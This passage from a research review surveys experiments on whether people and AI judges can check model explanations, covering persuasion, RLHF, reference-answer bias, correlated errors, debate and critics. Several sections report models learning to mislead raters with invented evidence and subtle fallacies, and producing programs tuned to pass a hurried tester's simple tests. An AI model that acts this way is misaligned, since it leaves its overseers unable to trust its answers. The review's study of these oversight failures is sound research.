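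Ajwani and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo check explanations for ten persuasive strategies. On the commonsense questions, it labelled 79% to 90% of explanations as stressing the chosen answer's advantages over the other options, and 67% to 79% as using evidence selectively. It labelled only 10% to 28% as containing a logical fallacy.

In a separate task, the models had to misstate how two sentences were related, and over 90% of those explanations reframed the question. In one example, the first sentence said that two boys in shorts and sandals were throwing pebbles from a dirt path into water, which plainly implies the second, that two boys were throwing pebbles into water. GPT-4 argued that the first sentence did not settle whether the second was true, because the second left out the boys' clothes and the path. Each detail it mentioned was accurate, but GPT-4 had addressed whether the second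 sentence was a complete summary of the first instead of whether it followed from it.

A judge can't use these strategies as a sign that an answer is wrong. The analysis covered only wrong answers, and Ajwani and colleagues expect the same models to defend right answers with the same strategies.

### Training a model on people's approval

The models in those experiments misled people because researchers had asked them to argue for wrong answers. A common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), could produce a similar result without any such request. Developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those ratings, and then adjust the first model so that its answers get high predicted ratings. If raters approve of some wrong answers, the training rewards whatever made those answers convincing.

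Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks. In one, 35 people had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a story several thousand words long, and could see the model's choice and its argument. In the other, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Participants did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

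Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. The table shows how the judges' errors changed.

| Task | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training | All verdicts that were wrong, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Story questions, general-purpose reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
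| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Random guessing between the two answers to a story question would have been wrong 50% of the time, so people judging the first trained model's answers did worse than chance. They had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

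Before training, the arguments for wrong answers were often easy to recognize as wrong. One supported answer A at the start and B at the end. After training, the arguments were more consistent, with more convincing invented evidence and subtler fallacies.

The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on test cases, and wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests that a student wrote. Running a test is an independent check, but training had rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem, which in effect prepared them for the tests that a hurried person tends to choose. An interactive proof avoids this problem by choosing its tests at random.

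*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, December 2025) reported serious flaws in the training behind these results. The reward models for the story questions never saw the story, so they could reward arguments only for sounding right. The code also truncated the stories given to the model in training, which made 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. A model trained this way can't learn to be correct, so it can only get better at persuading.

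Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general-purpose reward model, but supplied the full stories, used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. The newer model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model's had stayed near 50%. When they removed the stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing stories therefore explain much of the original failure, and the choice of model or the reasoning step probably explains some of the rest.

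Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. That model's set-up had a milder version of the same flaw, because the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. The judges' verdicts still show that people can accept many more wrong answers when a model has been trained to score well with a reward model that can't check the facts. The verdicts are weak evidence that ordinary training has this effect when both models have the information they need. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues also found that models trained directly on correctness became more accurate, and that their wrong answers misled people far less often.

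Even a well-informed reward model would not remove the problem for first-principles explanations at the edge of what people know, because the raters themselves may be unable to tell whether an argument is right. They would then be somewhat like a reward model without access to the story.

### Explanations that make an answer easier to verify

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps someone decide when it makes the AI's answer easier to verify. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person must either solve the maze or trust the AI. If the AI draws the route, the person can follow it and catch any mistake, even if the AI is often wrong. The route is like a certificate for a problem in NP, which can be used to check a "yes" answer quickly.

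The route can confirm that the maze has an exit, but a route that runs into a wall doesn't show that there is none. It also helps with only some questions. Fok and Weld expect that a route to one exit would be little use if the AI had to say which of three exits was nearest, because the person would still have to work out the routes to the other two.

To support this account, Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from published experiments and looked for cases in which people working with an AI beat both the people alone and the AI alone. This happened in all five results with explanations that allowed verification. It also happened in three of the other 24, but in those three, people did just as well when shown only the AI's answer and a confidence score.

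The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results had appeared, and deciding whether an explanation allows verification is partly a matter of judgment. Most of the explanations that failed were also highlighted words or lists of influential factors rather than written arguments.

Steyvers and colleagues found that matching an explanation's wording to the model's confidence improved people's sense of which answers were right but did not make their own answers more accurate. So explanations can carry useful information without making an answer verifiable, though that information may not lead to better decisions.

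Fok and Weld's argument seems to favour derivations, because they set out every step for inspection, but only when the judge knows enough to recognise a correct solution. Anyone who knows that walls block the way can check a route through a maze, but checking a physics derivation requires knowing which steps are legitimate. The high-school graduates in Palod and colleagues' experiment saw the model's full reasoning and still accepted 54% of the wrong answers.

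### What people gain from research of their own

One of Fok and Weld's five supporting cases is an influential 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues. People who chatted with a language model did better than unaided people and better than the model alone. This was true on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge in many subjects, and on the kind of story questions that Wen and colleagues later used. Bowman and colleagues suggested that strategies such as cross-examining the model helped.

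In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) went back to the transcripts and found little sign of this on MMLU. People sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and they were most accurate when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the gain comes from a much simpler strategy, where people answer the questions they know and defer to the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows 30 answers out of 100, and the model gets 70% of any batch right. The person answers the 30 correctly and copies the model on the other 70, of which 49 are right. The total of 79 beats the 70 the model would get alone, yet the person has accepted all 21 of the model's wrong answers to the questions they didn't know. Once the model also knows those 30 answers, the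 person adds nothing to its score.

The transcripts don't prove that people used this strategy. Harder questions probably lead to both more messages and more mistakes, so the extra messages may not have caused the mistakes. On the story questions, the number of messages was not significantly related to accuracy. People could not have known those answers beforehand, so their gains must have come from something else.

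Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments with questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. In the preliminary one, 192 people chatted with a model before answering. The model alone scored 75% and the people it assisted scored 69%, so on average they would have done better to copy its answers. People who also saw arguments for both answers scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score. The extended version of the paper (Recchia and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two-sided arguments improved accuracy on questions the model got wrong. This fits Palod and colleagues' finding that people shown such arguments rarely accepted wrong answers.

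The main experiment gave people far more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each one, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

People with the list got 73% of the questions right and those without it got 74%, not a significant difference. GPT-4 got 75% right, so someone who accepted all its answers without reading them would have done about as well as people who each spent about 16 hours on research.

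Doing this research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. One wrote, about a wrong answer, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Another looked up the points on GPT-4's list and took the findings as confirmation because they agreed with its answer. Web pages are independent of GPT-4 in that it did not write them, but a search may never reach the mistake when GPT-4 chooses what to look up. On the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that on average only 39% of its suggested points were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

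Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Some rise would be reasonable even without bias. If an answer has a 75% chance of being right and a search would expose one in five wrong answers, a search that finds nothing raises the chance to about 79%. People's confidence also rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research gave them some information. But a judge may give too much weight to a fruitless search that had little chance of finding the error.

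Recchia and colleagues stress that their null results apply to two simple methods and are little evidence about scalable oversight in general. A useful minimum standard from their work is that a method for supervising a model should do better than simply accepting whatever the model says.

### Short tasks and lay judges

The people in these experiments had minutes to judge an explanation, and most knew little about the subject, whereas a specialist checking a derivation may spend days on it, consult colleagues and rework the hard steps. Palod and colleagues deliberately chose participants who could not solve the problems. That suits a study of persuasion, but we can learn little from it about judges who can check a step. Wen and colleagues did recruit experienced programmers, but didn't compare them with more or less skilled ones. None of these studies gave experts a long derivation in their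 own field, so we can't use them to estimate how often such experts would miss a flaw.

The models were also much weaker than current ones, and the share of wrong answers was often artificially high. If people accepted right and wrong answers at the rates Palod and colleagues found for one-sided arguments, but the model was right 95% of the time, only about 4% of the accepted answers would be wrong. People might become less watchful if they rarely saw errors, and an experiment where half the answers are wrong can't measure that.

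Most of these experiments also score the judge on the final answer. If a derivation reached the right answer through an invalid step, a judge who accepted the answer would be scored as correct, and one who rejected it because of that step would be scored as wrong. Accepting the faulty proof about the cubic polynomial would count as correct, because its theorem is true. Danry and colleagues classified explanations by their logic, but those explanations were brief reasons for believing or doubting a headline, whereas a derivation can contain one bad step among hundreds of good ones.

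## Experiments in which AI models check written reasoning

Most of the people in those experiments lacked time, knowledge or both. A second AI model may have more of both, and developers already use models to grade answers, review code and monitor other models' reasoning. Such a model could replace a persuadable human judge if it actually checks the argument and doesn't repeat the mistakes of the model that wrote it.

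### Checking the answer instead of the argument

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models as checkers of solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 questions in numbered steps, which gave 237 solutions. The researchers planted no errors, so the models had made every mistake themselves.

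The researchers recorded whether each final answer was right and which step, if any, contained the first false statement. Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all 237, and GPT-5.5 challenged its verdicts. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. A false statement counted as an error even if the solution later corrected it, but a skipped proof did not.

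Eight models then checked the solutions for errors and gave the location of any they found. They did this first without a reference answer, then with the correct answer, which they were told was correct. The instructions included a warning that a right answer can follow from bad reasoning.

Giving the checkers the reference answer raised their average balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound solutions passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

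| Solutions | Number | Flagged without the answer | Flagged with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answer | 83 | 65% | 95% |
| Right final answer, false step | 24 | 52% | 44% |
| No error | 130 | 35% | 24% |

Error detection rose by 29.9 percentage points when the final answer was wrong. When the final answer was right but a step was false, detection fell by 8.3 points (95% interval from a fall of 19.6 to a rise of 3.0). The second result is no evidence of a gain, but it doesn't establish a loss because the interval includes zero.

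Flagging every solution whose answer differs from the reference requires no physics and no reading of the steps. This rule would score 0.888 on these solutions, well above the average checker, but it would miss all 24 hidden errors. The checkers' overall score improved much more than their ability to name the first false step, which rose from 26.1% to 37.9% of flawed solutions.

Nobody has a reference answer for a new first-principles explanation, so the tests in which checkers had none are the better guide. Results varied widely in these tests. Claude Fable 5, the best checker, flagged 73% of flawed solutions and only 4% of sound ones, while checkers on average flagged 62% and 35%. If one derivation in ten is flawed, a pass from Fable 5 lowers the chance of an error from 10% to about 3%. A pass from a checker with the average rates lowers it only to about 6%, and five out of six of that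 checker's objections would be false alarms.

### When the trusted answer is wrong

The table compares different solutions, which may differ in other ways. Yeadon and colleagues therefore ran a swap experiment, changing only the reference answer. For each of 82 solutions with wrong answers, they told seven of the checkers that the solution's answer was correct.

When given a false reference answer, the checkers flagged flawed solutions 65.9 points less often than when given the true answer, and 38.9 points less often than when given no answer. Fable 5 flagged 83% of these solutions without an answer but only 19% with the false one. In 177 cases, a checker working without an answer had identified the exact false step. The checkers passed the solution in only two of those cases when given the true answer, but in 98 when given the false one.

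When Yeadon and colleagues made the reverse swap, attaching a wrong reference answer to 50 sound solutions, flagging rose by 58.0 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the checker blamed a step in the working rather than the conclusion. A judge who saw only that objection would think the checker had found a specific mistake in the physics.

A checker can reasonably be less strict when a reliable source confirms an answer. Among these solutions, only 24 of the 154 with right answers contained an error. The checker's approval then depends partly on that source, so a judge who treats the two as separate pieces of evidence counts the same evidence twice. Reference answers can also be wrong without tampering. Of the 99 questions that the researchers reviewed closely, 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or made no physical sense. The researchers corrected the answers they kept before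 running the experiment.

The result for hidden errors is much less certain than the swap result. It comes from only 24 solutions, and the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of them. When the physicists and the AI reviewers both named a false step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected by chance. The reviewers also knew the reference answers, which may have led them to miss errors themselves. The swap result depends mainly on whether the final answer was right, and the physicists and the AI reviewers agreed on that 95.6% of the time.

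Most of the hidden errors also had little effect. Some were corrected within the solution, and others were in side remarks or in calculations that left the result unchanged. Only two of the 24 solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. One was for a problem that asked how many of a set of physical quantities were below 14. The solution contained a false claim that two of the quantities were exactly equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, both below 14, so the count was still right.

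### Solving the problem, then confirming the answer

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, created many more cases of bad reasoning with a correct answer. They took correct solutions to school and competition mathematics problems and damaged the reasoning in each by removing a premise from the question, shuffling the steps, deleting an essential step, or replacing the argument with a circular one. Nine reasoning models then graded the solutions from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing the flaw.

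The models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems themselves and detected at least 97.4% of flawed solutions that had wrong answers. But when a flawed solution had the right answer, detection fell to 25.2% for OpenAI's o1, an older model, and to 51.6% for GPT-5. Fable 5 did best, at 83.4%.

A group of 195 people solved 80.8% of the problems and noticed 74.5% of the flaws behind right answers. The drop was much smaller than the models', but the comparison favours the people because their problems all came from the easier school-level set. The models also faced competition problems, on which they did worse. The people also graded harshly, marking down 17% of sound solutions. Fable 5 still noticed more flaws than they did.

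To see how the checkers went wrong, Sun and colleagues had another model classify their written reasoning. Many checkers solved the problem themselves and confirmed that the answer matched, which tests the conclusion independently but not the argument. They then often overlooked the flaw, or noticed something odd and explained it away. The classifications are rough, since they matched human ones only 74% of the time.

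In one example, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution attributes the answer of 20 trucks to a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra dismissed the invented principle as unnecessary but gave the solution full marks, crediting it with reasoning equivalent to t + 2t = 60. The solution never wrote that equation, so the model was grading a derivation it had supplied itself. The grade is generous but not absurd, because the solution did say that 20 trucks and double that number of cars make 60 vehicles.

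Sun and colleagues also tested whether the right answer caused these approvals. For each of four models whose internal workings are open to researchers, they took flawed solutions that the model had accepted and raised the final answer by one, leaving the reasoning unchanged. The models reversed between 50.5% and 87.3% of their verdicts. This shows that many approvals depended on the answer. It doesn't show that the models had become better at seeing the flaw, because a wrong answer is itself a good reason to reject a solution.

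Some of the failures may come from different standards of rigour. Sun and colleagues count a missing inferential step as a flaw, whereas Yeadon and colleagues' rules do not treat an omitted derivation as an error. All nine models did poorly on missing steps, even with instructions and examples, and people did little better than chance. A mathematician may reasonably pass over a gap that they can fill, but a judge who cannot fill it needs to know that it is there. A checker that fills gaps without reporting them is therefore least useful to such judges, who depend on it most.

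### Naming the flaw

A model may correctly judge that a solution is flawed but misidentify the error. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) assembled five collections of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other subjects, with experts' notes on what was wrong. They tested whether models could tell flawed solutions from correct ones, and whether the models could identify the same error as the expert.

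On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at recognising that a solution was flawed, but worse at saying why. The hardest test used arguments about computer programs that reached the right verdict, such as "this program is incorrect", for a wrong reason. The best model identified the problem in 40.1% of these arguments, compared with a best score of 76.8% for flawed arguments about programs in general.

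Human experts matched the reference explanation for only 26.4% of the arguments in the hardest test, so part of the difficulty may be deciding what counts as the error. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and another model judged whether their explanations matched the expert's. Still, the drop for arguments with correct conclusions agrees with the other two studies, although the three studies cover quite different flaws and subjects.

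In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models in a setting closer to real proofs. They planted errors in solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and produced 48 proofs for grading out of 7. Two human experts gave grades within one point of each other on 85% of the proofs. None of the models agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

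### A model that checks its own work

Asking a model to check its own explanation takes the fewest resources, but a model that uses a wrong idea to write an argument may use the same idea to approve it. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) measured how often models agree with themselves. They asked each of ten models to produce something with a stated property, such as an example of a concept or an answer with an incomplete justification, and then asked the same model whether its output had that property. The tests covered 491 concepts.

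The researchers compared the results with a set of clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. AI models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of these mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for the models' scores on medical exam questions. In the fitted statistical model, the odds of repeating a mistake were roughly three times as high with perfect self-agreement as with chance-level self-agreement.

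This is a correlation across only ten models. Within a single model, self-agreement on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that a general tendency to say "yes" could also raise self-agreement. The result counts against treating a model's approval of its own explanation as evidence that the explanation is right, but it gives no reason to prefer an inconsistent model.

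### When different models make the same mistake

An AI checker from another company may still have learned from much of the same text and by similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. One set of multiple-choice questions was answered by 71 models. When two models were both wrong on a question, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Sharing a developer raised the rate by only about two percentage points. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

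Part of this agreement may be harmless. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and if the answer key is wrong, good models will be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. But such agreement can still mislead a judge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports that model judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy. Yeadon and colleagues found no significant favouritism when checkers read solutions from their own model family, but their samples could have revealed only a large effect.

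The danger for a judge is that both models accept the same false claim, because then neither raises an alarm. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability of this. If the two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, it is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, 4% of false claims will get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the share rises to 9.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers the share to 8.2%, while halving one model's error rate and leaving the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 6.3%. Making one checker more accurate can therefore help more than making the two checkers' errors less correlated.

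Gorbett and colleagues read verdicts from the internal activity of 15 models. With one method, errors had an average correlation of 0.26 in pairs from different families and 0.36 in pairs from the same family. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower in different-family pairs, at 8.9% against 9.8%. With another method it was slightly higher, at 8.9% against 8.4%. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which examined rough numerical estimates, also found that family made no clear difference.

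Adding more models to a panel helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors were so strongly correlated that the panel carried about as much information as two independent voters. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent voters of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The best single model did about as well as the majority vote, or better. The study counted an answer as right if it agreed with most of 100 human annotators. Some of the sentences are ambiguous, so the shared errors may include reasonable readings that most annotators didn't choose.

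The same pattern appears on questions that depend less on interpretation. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but it was often outvoted. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

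A judge who doesn't know the truth can still expose some errors that two models share by asking them about opposite claims. If both models accept "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", they share at least one error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say "yes", Gorbett and colleagues found that this test exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers. The test misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent. A proof checker such as Lean avoids this problem because it applies fixed rules and isn't trained on the text that misled the models.

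### Collecting objections instead of votes

These measurements are a reason not to treat agreement as proof, but a second model may still find something the first missed. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) distinguishes several ways a reviewer can be independent. The reviewer may not have seen the conversation that produced the work, may have no memory of an earlier review, may have no reason to defer to the author, or may be a different model.

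Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces written by one model (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). Two reviews by that model, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors on average. One such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. But this was not significantly more than two reviews by the strongest outside model found, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A weaker outside model did no better than the model that wrote the pieces. The study has a single author, and the records for the same-model reviews lack the raw output, so the exact figures need replication.

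A vote discards an objection that only one reviewer raises, yet one correct objection is enough to refute a derivation. It is therefore better to collect every objection than to count approvals, but this also brings in every false alarm. If three reviewers each independently flagged 35% of sound arguments, about 73% of sound arguments would draw at least one objection. Someone then has to decide which objections are right. This is easiest when the reviewer identifies the faulty step and proposes a test that the judge can carry out.

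## Experiments on debate and outside criticism

Debate helps a judge somewhat in deciding which objections are right, because each side can answer the other. Most experiments compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. Researchers usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so the judge learns nothing from which side it takes.

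The early results favoured debate when the debaters could quote a text that the judge could not see. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people, most of them from a university debate team, argued about science-fiction stories that the judges had not read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, but debate had no advantage when GPT-4 did the arguing. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found an advantage with AI debaters. Human judges scored 88% after debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% with no help, and AI judges scored 76%, 54% and 48%. In both experiments, software marked the genuine quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without this check, a debater defending a wrong answer could make up a different story. In *On scalable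 oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), AI judges worked on nine tasks. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but on the six with no hidden text it did little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

A first-principles explanation is more like those six tasks, because the judge can see all its premises and steps but lacks the ability to assess them.

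### Judges who start from a false belief

Readers also bring their own beliefs to an explanation, some of them wrong. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied this in five experiments with 507 people. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, ten on each of ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and the printing of human organs. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it paid for exploratory research and then decided such flights were not viable.

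Before reading any argument, each person chose between two general claims, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. About half chose the false claim. They then picked one of two specific statements, read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. In the consultancy version, only one copy argued, for one of the statements.

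| | Judges | Right before | Right after | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4 of 38 | 19 of 54 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 18 of 41 | 16 of 39 |

Judges chose between two statements, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The accuracy of those who read debates started below 50% and ended at 57.6%. A group of 92 people guessing at random would do at least that well about 9% of the time, so the experiment doesn't firmly establish that people judge better than chance after a debate.

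The rise from 41.3% is statistically significant, and the last two columns are evidence against the possibility that a confusing debate just made people guess again at random, which would also raise accuracy that started below 50%. People guessing at random would give up right answers as often as wrong ones, but these judges gave up 11% of their right answers and corrected 35% of their wrong ones. After consultancy the two rates were 44% and 41%, roughly what we would expect if most people went along with a consultant who was right half the time. Consultancy also raised average confidence more, from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with 58 to 68 after debate.

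Debate helped the misinformed judges most, but their accuracy stayed below chance. Accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among judges who began with the false general claim, and from 61.7% to 70.2% among those who began with the true one. Neither change is statistically significant on its own, and the misinformed group had more room to improve.

Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. For example, someone who had learned from the debate that supersonic airliners had flown could use that fact to answer the question. They scored 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the question they answered beforehand. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over to other questions on the same topic. However, the 95% interval runs from 49% to 67%, so the score might be no better than guessing.

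Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had found a similar pattern on a subject people hold stronger beliefs about. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and had GPT-4o argue about 121 factual claims. Their accuracy as judges rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies.

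People with mainstream views scored 71.1% after debate and 55.9% after consultancy. The abstract calls this 15.2-point difference a gain, but debate raised their accuracy by only 6.9 points, and the rest of the difference comes mostly from consultancy lowering it. When a judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge gave up the right answer about half the time. Among sceptics, debate led consultancy by 4.7 points, which was not significant.

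### AI models as judges of the same debates

Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to AI judges, with mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Three other commercial models showed no significant change.

Most of these models had probably learned the facts in training, so they had few mistakes to correct. To create misinformed judges, the researchers instructed models to hold the false general belief. When half the judges were assigned the false belief and half the true one, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1%. But it lowered the accuracy of misinformed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 from 13.1% to 8.1%. The researchers had told each model to answer from its assigned point of view but to change its mind if the debate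 gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false belief may therefore have understood the argument but stayed in its assigned role.

### Panels of judges

Several judges together might do better than one. Carro and colleagues tested this on their human data by grouping people who had read the same debate into panels of three, 72 in all, and giving more weight to the votes of confident members. The panels' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result in the study.

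However, the researchers formed these panels afterwards from people in three of the experiments, so no panel ever met. Most of the panels' accuracy also came from their members' individual judgments. In a similar pool of individual judgments, 61.3% were right after the debate, so weighted voting seems to have added about four points. The weights may have helped because more confident judgments were right more often. In that pool, 74% of judgments with a confidence of at least 75 were right.

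Discussion did not have the same effect. In another experiment, small groups read the debate and then discussed it for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

Discussion among identical AI judges may even favour the wrong side. The researchers set up panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed some to start from the true belief and the others from the false one. After the debate, the judges exchanged views. In panels of seven, outnumbered judges who held the right answer gave it up 16.5% of the time, while outnumbered judges who held the wrong answer corrected it only 8.6% of the time. In panels of three, the figures were 25.8% and 17.7%, even though the judges with the right answer had reported more confidence.

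This could mean that the wrong positions were more persuasive or, as Carro and colleagues acknowledge, that the models followed the instruction to believe something false more stubbornly. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models and assigned backgrounds. In mixed panels of seven, minority judges gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and corrected wrong ones 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. For panels of three, the difference between uniform and mixed panels could be due to chance. Forcing three identical judges to agree lowered accuracy the most, from 49.0% to 44.0%.

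### When a critic helps

In those debates, one side always had to defend a falsehood. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used a format closer to ordinary review. A strong model writes a solution and argues for it. Another copy of the same model, the critic, decides whether it agrees and explains why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. In the comparison condition, the solver argues for its answer without a critic.

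The judges could see the whole problem and solution. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges that reached the correct verdict had done some checking of their own.

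| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change in judge's score with a critic | Judge did its own checking, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
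| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The critic helped in the top three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. Where it helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected right ones about as often as before. The critic gave the judges something definite to test, such as an input on which the program would fail. The size of the gain is less certain than its existence, because the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 with a simpler prompt.

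A critic does not always help when checking is easier than solving. In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at recognising right answers than at producing them, but two of the judges did not benefit from a critic. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic also had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairings without a gain, critic and judge were about equally good at this.

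The judge also had to check what the critic said. The three judges that improved worked through the problem themselves whether or not there was a critic. The other two, which got no more accurate with a critic, did less checking of their own once it had spoken and tended to summarise its opinion as if it were evidence.

A single critique was enough, since judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as those who also read the rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. Leaving out the rebuttals makes the method cheaper to run, but it is unclear how much the judge adds. Where the critic helped, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's own, so anyone willing to trust the critic could have used its verdict directly. The judge's checking would matter more if the critic had a reason to mislead, but these critics were free to agree with the solver whenever they assessed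 its answer as correct.

Five pairings are also too few to separate the two conditions, which were either both present or both absent in each pairing. The pairings that improved were the most capable, so general ability may explain the difference. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later account that adds a mathematics task, describes the condition more simply, saying that debate helps when the judge is above a certain level of capability.

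### Critics that invent flaws

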